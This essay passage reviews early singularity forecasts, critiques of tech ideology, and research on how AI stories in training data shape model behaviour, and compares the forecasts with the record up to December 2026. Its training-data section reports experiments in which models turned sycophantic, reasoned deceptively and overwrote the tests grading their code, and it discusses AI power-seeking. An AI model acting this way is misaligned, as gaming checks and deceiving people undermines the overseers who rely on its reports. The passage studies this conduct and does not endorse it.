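In 2023 Stross, whose own *Accelerando* grew out of discussions on the Extropians' list, made the broader accusation that Silicon Valley's billionaires grew up on American science fiction and "have mistaken cautionary tales" for a road map (quoted in Boucher and McAvan). He repeated a popular joke about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

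The accusation fits some books better than others. Anyone who wanted to build the economy of *Accelerando* would have missed Stross's point, since most of humanity dies in the novel. But Banks's Culture novels are not cautionary tales. Banks told Roberts that they probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much, and joked "La Culture: c'est moi."

Boucher and McAvan therefore think the novels instead provide a ready-made vision of benevolent machines, which executives can use to justify disruption until those machines arrive. They point to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does harmful things for good ends and is usually proved right. A company that expects to create abundance for everyone might excuse its own conduct in the same way. This is an interpretation of the books' appeal, and Boucher and McAvan themselves warn against assuming that science fiction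 strictly determines what the industry does. To show that the novels had changed a decision, they would need evidence such as company records or a leader's account of it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known argument about ancestry in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism hopes for the spread of intelligence through the universe, effective altruism for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Their argument has roughly these steps:

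1. The seven movements overlap in their members, ideas and hopes.
2. Those ideas descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
3. The same ideas inspired much of the effort to build AGI, and discriminatory attitudes came with them.
4. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

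The record supports the overlap. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg argued with one another on the Extropians' list, and several later helped shape research on AI risk. The link to eugenics has some support too. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. When it resurfaced in 2023, he apologised, called it disgusting and wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

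It is much less clear that eugenics explains why people want to build AGI. When these writers named their inspirations, they mostly named Good, Vinge, Moravec and Drexler, whose arguments concern machines, not human heredity. James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the argument by comparing the acronym to a conspiracy theory and objecting that it ignores left-wing transhumanists. Members of the bundle also disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Kurzweil welcomes it, while Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from building it. Step 4 does not depend on this history, because a general system would be equally hard to test whoever first wanted one.

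Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, attacked the forecasts themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that colonies on Mars, uploads and superintelligence are far less plausible than their promoters claim, and that exponential trends such as those Kurzweil relied on always end. He called the whole outlook an "ideology of technological salvation". In his view, it reduces every problem to one of technology, suits the businesses of the people who hold it, and promises an escape from death and other limits.

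Becker is right that exponential growth ends, but a trend in AI could stop either before or after machines surpass people. His doubts were also easier to defend for Mars and uploads than for intellectual work. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2026 some of the best engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. The charge that people believe what suits them is a good reason to examine their evidence closely, but it does not settle whether the forecast is true. Neither does comparing the singularity to a religion, as commentators did as early as 1998.

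Amodei agrees with part of the criticism. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it dangerous to talk about practical goals in essentially religious terms, or for company leaders to sound like prophets. In the 2026 essay, he made the same complaint about people who treat disaster as inevitable. But he defended fiction as "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future", and regretted that it had become so entangled with a narrow subculture. This is a reasonable defence of reading novels for possibilities, but it does not cover Musk's use of the word "probable".

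### Stories about machines in the training data

Companies train large language models on enormous collections of text, which include stories about AI and arguments about its dangers. Amodei suggested in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stories of machines rebelling against people could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and cause it to rebel. The section is headed with a line by HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

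1. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in all kinds of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different sorts of character speak and act.
2. AI systems are one sort of character. If the text mostly describes them as deceitful or hungry for power, the model learns to expect this of them.
3. In later training, or post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant that describes itself as an AI. Amodei's researchers believe this mostly selects among characters the model has already learned.
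4. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may fall back on what it learned to expect an AI to do.

Amodei thinks a model might seek power because it has picked up the personality of a fictional villain, whether or not power would help it do anything. Omohundro and Bostrom argued instead that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to seek power. Amodei thinks their argument wrongly assumes a machine devoted to a single goal.

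In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that training a model on a description can change its behaviour without any examples. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that replies in German. When they prompted a model to act as that chatbot, it could answer in German, although the training data included none of the chatbot's replies. This worked only when the data included many rewordings of the description.

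In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking, getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that the company's model Claude often cheats this way and the other that it never does. Neither set showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code. Ordinary post-training removed the most serious of these behaviours.

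Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pretraining had finished. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained several models on text that differed in how much it discussed AI behaving well or badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Extra artificial documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against people's wishes) made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

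This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which are many times bigger and go through much longer post-training. The researchers also deliberately increased the share of such documents, so the size of the effect does not show how much harm ordinary training data does.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied larger models, which were older versions of Claude. They found that training a model on stories of AIs behaving well improved its behaviour, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on cases like those in the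 test also improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Stories of AIs behaving well can therefore help, apparently even when they do not closely match the situations in which the model is tested.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fiction and essays written before 2000. Tice and colleagues used artificial documents to change the balance of their models' training data, and Hu and colleagues wrote artificial documents about a particular modern model. To measure the influence of the early works, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. They would also have to decide how to handle reviews, summaries and later stories that repeat the same plots.

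The original books probably matter less than this later material. A thousand novels of 100,000 words each make up one ten-thousandth of a collection of a trillion words. The early literature also includes friendly machines, so a model trained on stories about the Blight and Colossus was probably also trained on stories about Banks's Minds, which are mostly kind to people. Much of the gloomiest text about AI is nonfiction, including the warnings that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote to prevent a disaster. A company could leave such warnings out of its training data, but its models would then be less able to help safety researchers with those dangers.

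## The early forecasts compared with the record to December 2026

By December 2026, most of the dates these writers had given for superhuman machines, or for computers fast enough to run them, had passed. The hardware dates are fairly easy to check, but those for superhuman intelligence are harder to judge because AI could do some intellectual work better than any person, though not yet nearly all of it.

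### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", which means by about 2033. His reasoning went as follows:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each. If every connection carries 100 signals a second, and each signal holds about 5 bits, the brain does roughly 10^17 operations per second. This was his upper bound. His lower bound was Moravec's 10^14, scaled up from the retina.
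2. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI laboratories would have similar machines up to ten years later.
3. Neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's wiring and its ways of learning for programmers to imitate them. Bostrom allowed 15 years for this and called it "a wild guess".
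4. Human-level AI would soon become superintelligent, because faster hardware would speed it up and engineers could copy skills from one machine to another.

He thought the neuroscience might not take long because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to have little detailed wiring at birth, which would leave programmers fewer built-in instructions to discover. When researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, that region learned to respond to visual features.

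Hardware reached the forecast speeds on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L performed 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and supercomputers passed the upper bound between 2016 and 2018. The neuroscience was not ready by 2012. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had presented the case for an early date without meaning to deny the case against it. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

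Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* that human-level AI would need only 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says supercomputers reached this speed in 2008. They must have reached it earlier, since Blue Gene/L was already 26 times faster in 2005. Human-level AI did not follow within a few years of either date.

### Dates and outcomes

| Forecast | Claim | Record to December 2026 |
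|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A general theory of problem solving, most probably by 2010, then machines that read English 5 to 10 years later and human-level problem solving a few years after that | No agreed theory, but machines read English by the early 2020s and solved major mathematical problems by 2026 |
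| Moravec, 1988 | A $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030 | Right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1999 | The same for $1,000 by about 2030, with a tenfold higher estimate | Nearly or already right, depending on what counts as an operation |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for a superhuman AI | Missed |
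| Yudkowsky, 1999 | "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020" | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, later version of "Staring into the Singularity" | Computing power matches the brain in 2021 | Supercomputers were fast enough on Bostrom's estimates, but no runaway followed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Still open |
| Hanson, 1998 | Explosive economic growth perhaps a century and a half away | Too early to judge |
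| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain by about 2019 | Wrong, on his estimate of the brain |

A $1,000 graphics card of 2025 did about 56 trillion operations per second at standard precision, and many more at the lower precision that AI programs often use. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 20,000 trillion operations per second, more than ten times what such a card could do even at its lowest precision.

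Kurzweil also made many forecasts for 2009, which test his method better than a single date. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split them into 172 statements for nine volunteers to judge, and allowed two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their verdicts and false or weakly false in 46%, and found the rest impossible to classify. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself had found him right on 102 of 108 predictions, or 127 of 147.

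Forecasts of human-level AI have a poorer record. Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of 95 dated forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates varied as much as non-experts'. The similar dates given by Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom are also weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Vinge relied on Moravec's estimate and Bostrom used it as his lower bound. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts he classified to one close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s.

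### Machines that make discoveries

The best evidence that Vinge's date range may hold comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The same month, an internal Claude model worked out the core of an algorithm that solves a standard logic problem much faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that the model had no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

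Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule, because it needed new ideas and not just steady work. AI can now supply such ideas, which is good evidence against Chislenko's fear that faster computers would give people only very fast insects.

People can still follow the results. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the logic result within days. So far this fits Hanson's view, that people could understand much of what cleverer minds discover, better than it fits Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish.

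Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much machines contribute to AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. If Claude finished its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only about 35% faster. The rapid rise is more striking than the level, but two figures six months apart are too few to establish a trend.

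The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. If it does, Vinge's and Bostrom's dates will both hold. A forecast cannot confirm those dates, however, and until this update even the author with the shortest timeline had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

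### Jobs, pay and output

In 1993, Vinge listed the automation of "higher and higher level jobs" as a sign of the approaching singularity, one that would leave truly productive work to a shrinking elite. In 1998, he added lasting unemployment to the signs.

Programming fits the first of these signs. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

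The wider labour market does not yet fit the second forecast. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0%. Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people a month in total. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

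Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the figures show no sign of explosive growth.

The data on pay give Vinge more support. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter. The year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. In 1998 Vinge had advised people to ask "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". But employees' share can fall for many reasons, and the figure does not isolate the effect of AI.

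Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster, and thought the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

### Teams of people and computers

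Vinge suggested chess teams of humans and computers as a research project, not as a symptom of progress toward the singularity. In the 2000s, such teams beat programs playing alone. By the late 2010s, the programs were so strong that a human partner had little to add and might overrule a better move.

Mathematics may be going the same way. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues on finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. Their work was useful, but it was a smaller role than Vinge hoped intelligence amplification would give people.

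### Murphy's Counterpoint

In 1998 Vinge gave the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" to his rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. He wrote that if the rule held, the year-2000 computer bug would be the first famous example of large systems being "nibbled to death by rats".

He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept using deterministic methods, but a shift to nondeterministic, "biological" methods would point to the singularity. He was willing to accept some unpredictability even in systems on which lives depended, because people had long trusted animals with their lives, and he gave Lassie as an example.

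Vinge expected biological descriptions to suit the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years, and this was one of his best predictions. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Engineers train a language model instead of writing its abilities line by line, and its output is usually partly random. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, a problem also familiar to people who study brains.

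Hardware kept getting faster in the early 2000s, when Vinge had expected progress to level off if machines could never think. By Bostrom's figures, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months between the end of 1997 and October 2005.

Software also kept pace. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year, doubling in efficiency in less than five months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do.

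A weaker version of the Counterpoint may still be true. With a fixed training method, each further step in a language model's performance usually needs several times more computing. Vinge called his own wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Without such a measure, nobody can strictly refute the claim.

### General ability from human text

None of these writers predicted that a program would gain general ability by learning to predict human text. Solomonoff came closest. He thought a machine should learn English for itself, because programming every shade of a word's meaning by hand would be too hard. Once the machine could read the world's electronic databases, he thought, its ability to solve problems might grow very quickly.

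Solomonoff expected the machine to start with simple sentences, as a child does, and he saw a general theory of problem solving as the main bottleneck. Companies instead trained models on huge, mixed collections of text, and the models' language, knowledge and reasoning improved together without such a theory.

Bostrom doubted backpropagation, the method that eventually worked. It adjusts each connection in a network according to how much that connection contributed to an error. He wrote that it suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". It also needed a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where these would come from outside specialised tasks. Training on text largely solves this problem, because the next word in the text serves as the correct answer. Bostrom had expected a machine to learn through cameras, microphones and robot limbs.

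Moravec expected robots to reason like people only by 2040, after they had mastered perception and movement, but machines were proving major theorems in 2026. His own map of human abilities makes this less surprising, because it placed theorem-proving well below hand-eye coordination in difficulty for machines.

Yudkowsky had planned to design a seed AI's thinking in detail. In his 2021 essay, he wrote that he wished he had remembered, when arguing with Hanson, that his claims about how well AI methods would generalise were only lower bounds. He suspected he had forgotten this, judging by how he felt when the game-playing program AlphaGo and the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared.

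### Right dates for the wrong reasons

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's method to noticing that the brain uses about 20 watts and predicting human-level AI for the year when computers can have 20 watts. Machines use both electricity and calculations very differently from brains.

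Limited computing power did hold the field back. Researchers knew about backpropagation in the 1980s, but it produced today's abilities only on vastly faster machines. Moravec was right about that obstacle, but overcoming it set the earliest possible date for advanced AI, not the likely one. AI could prove major theorems only about twenty years after a supercomputer first exceeded his 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge had allowed for such a delay when he predicted many false starts in software.

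A forecast with a wide range can also be right by luck. A 25-year range like Vinge's, placed at random in the twenty-first century, has about a one in four chance of including any given year. If dozens of people make such forecasts, several will be right whatever their reasoning.

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, Bostrom's date will be correct, although he expected programmers to get there by imitating the brain. Vinge's reasoning would deserve more credit, because he named a sign that later appeared. An economic explosion in the 2030s would mean that Hanson's date was more than a century too late, but it would not refute his argument that a technology must first improve almost every kind of capital. In 2026, machines were solving famous mathematical problems while output per hour grew by only 2.1%.
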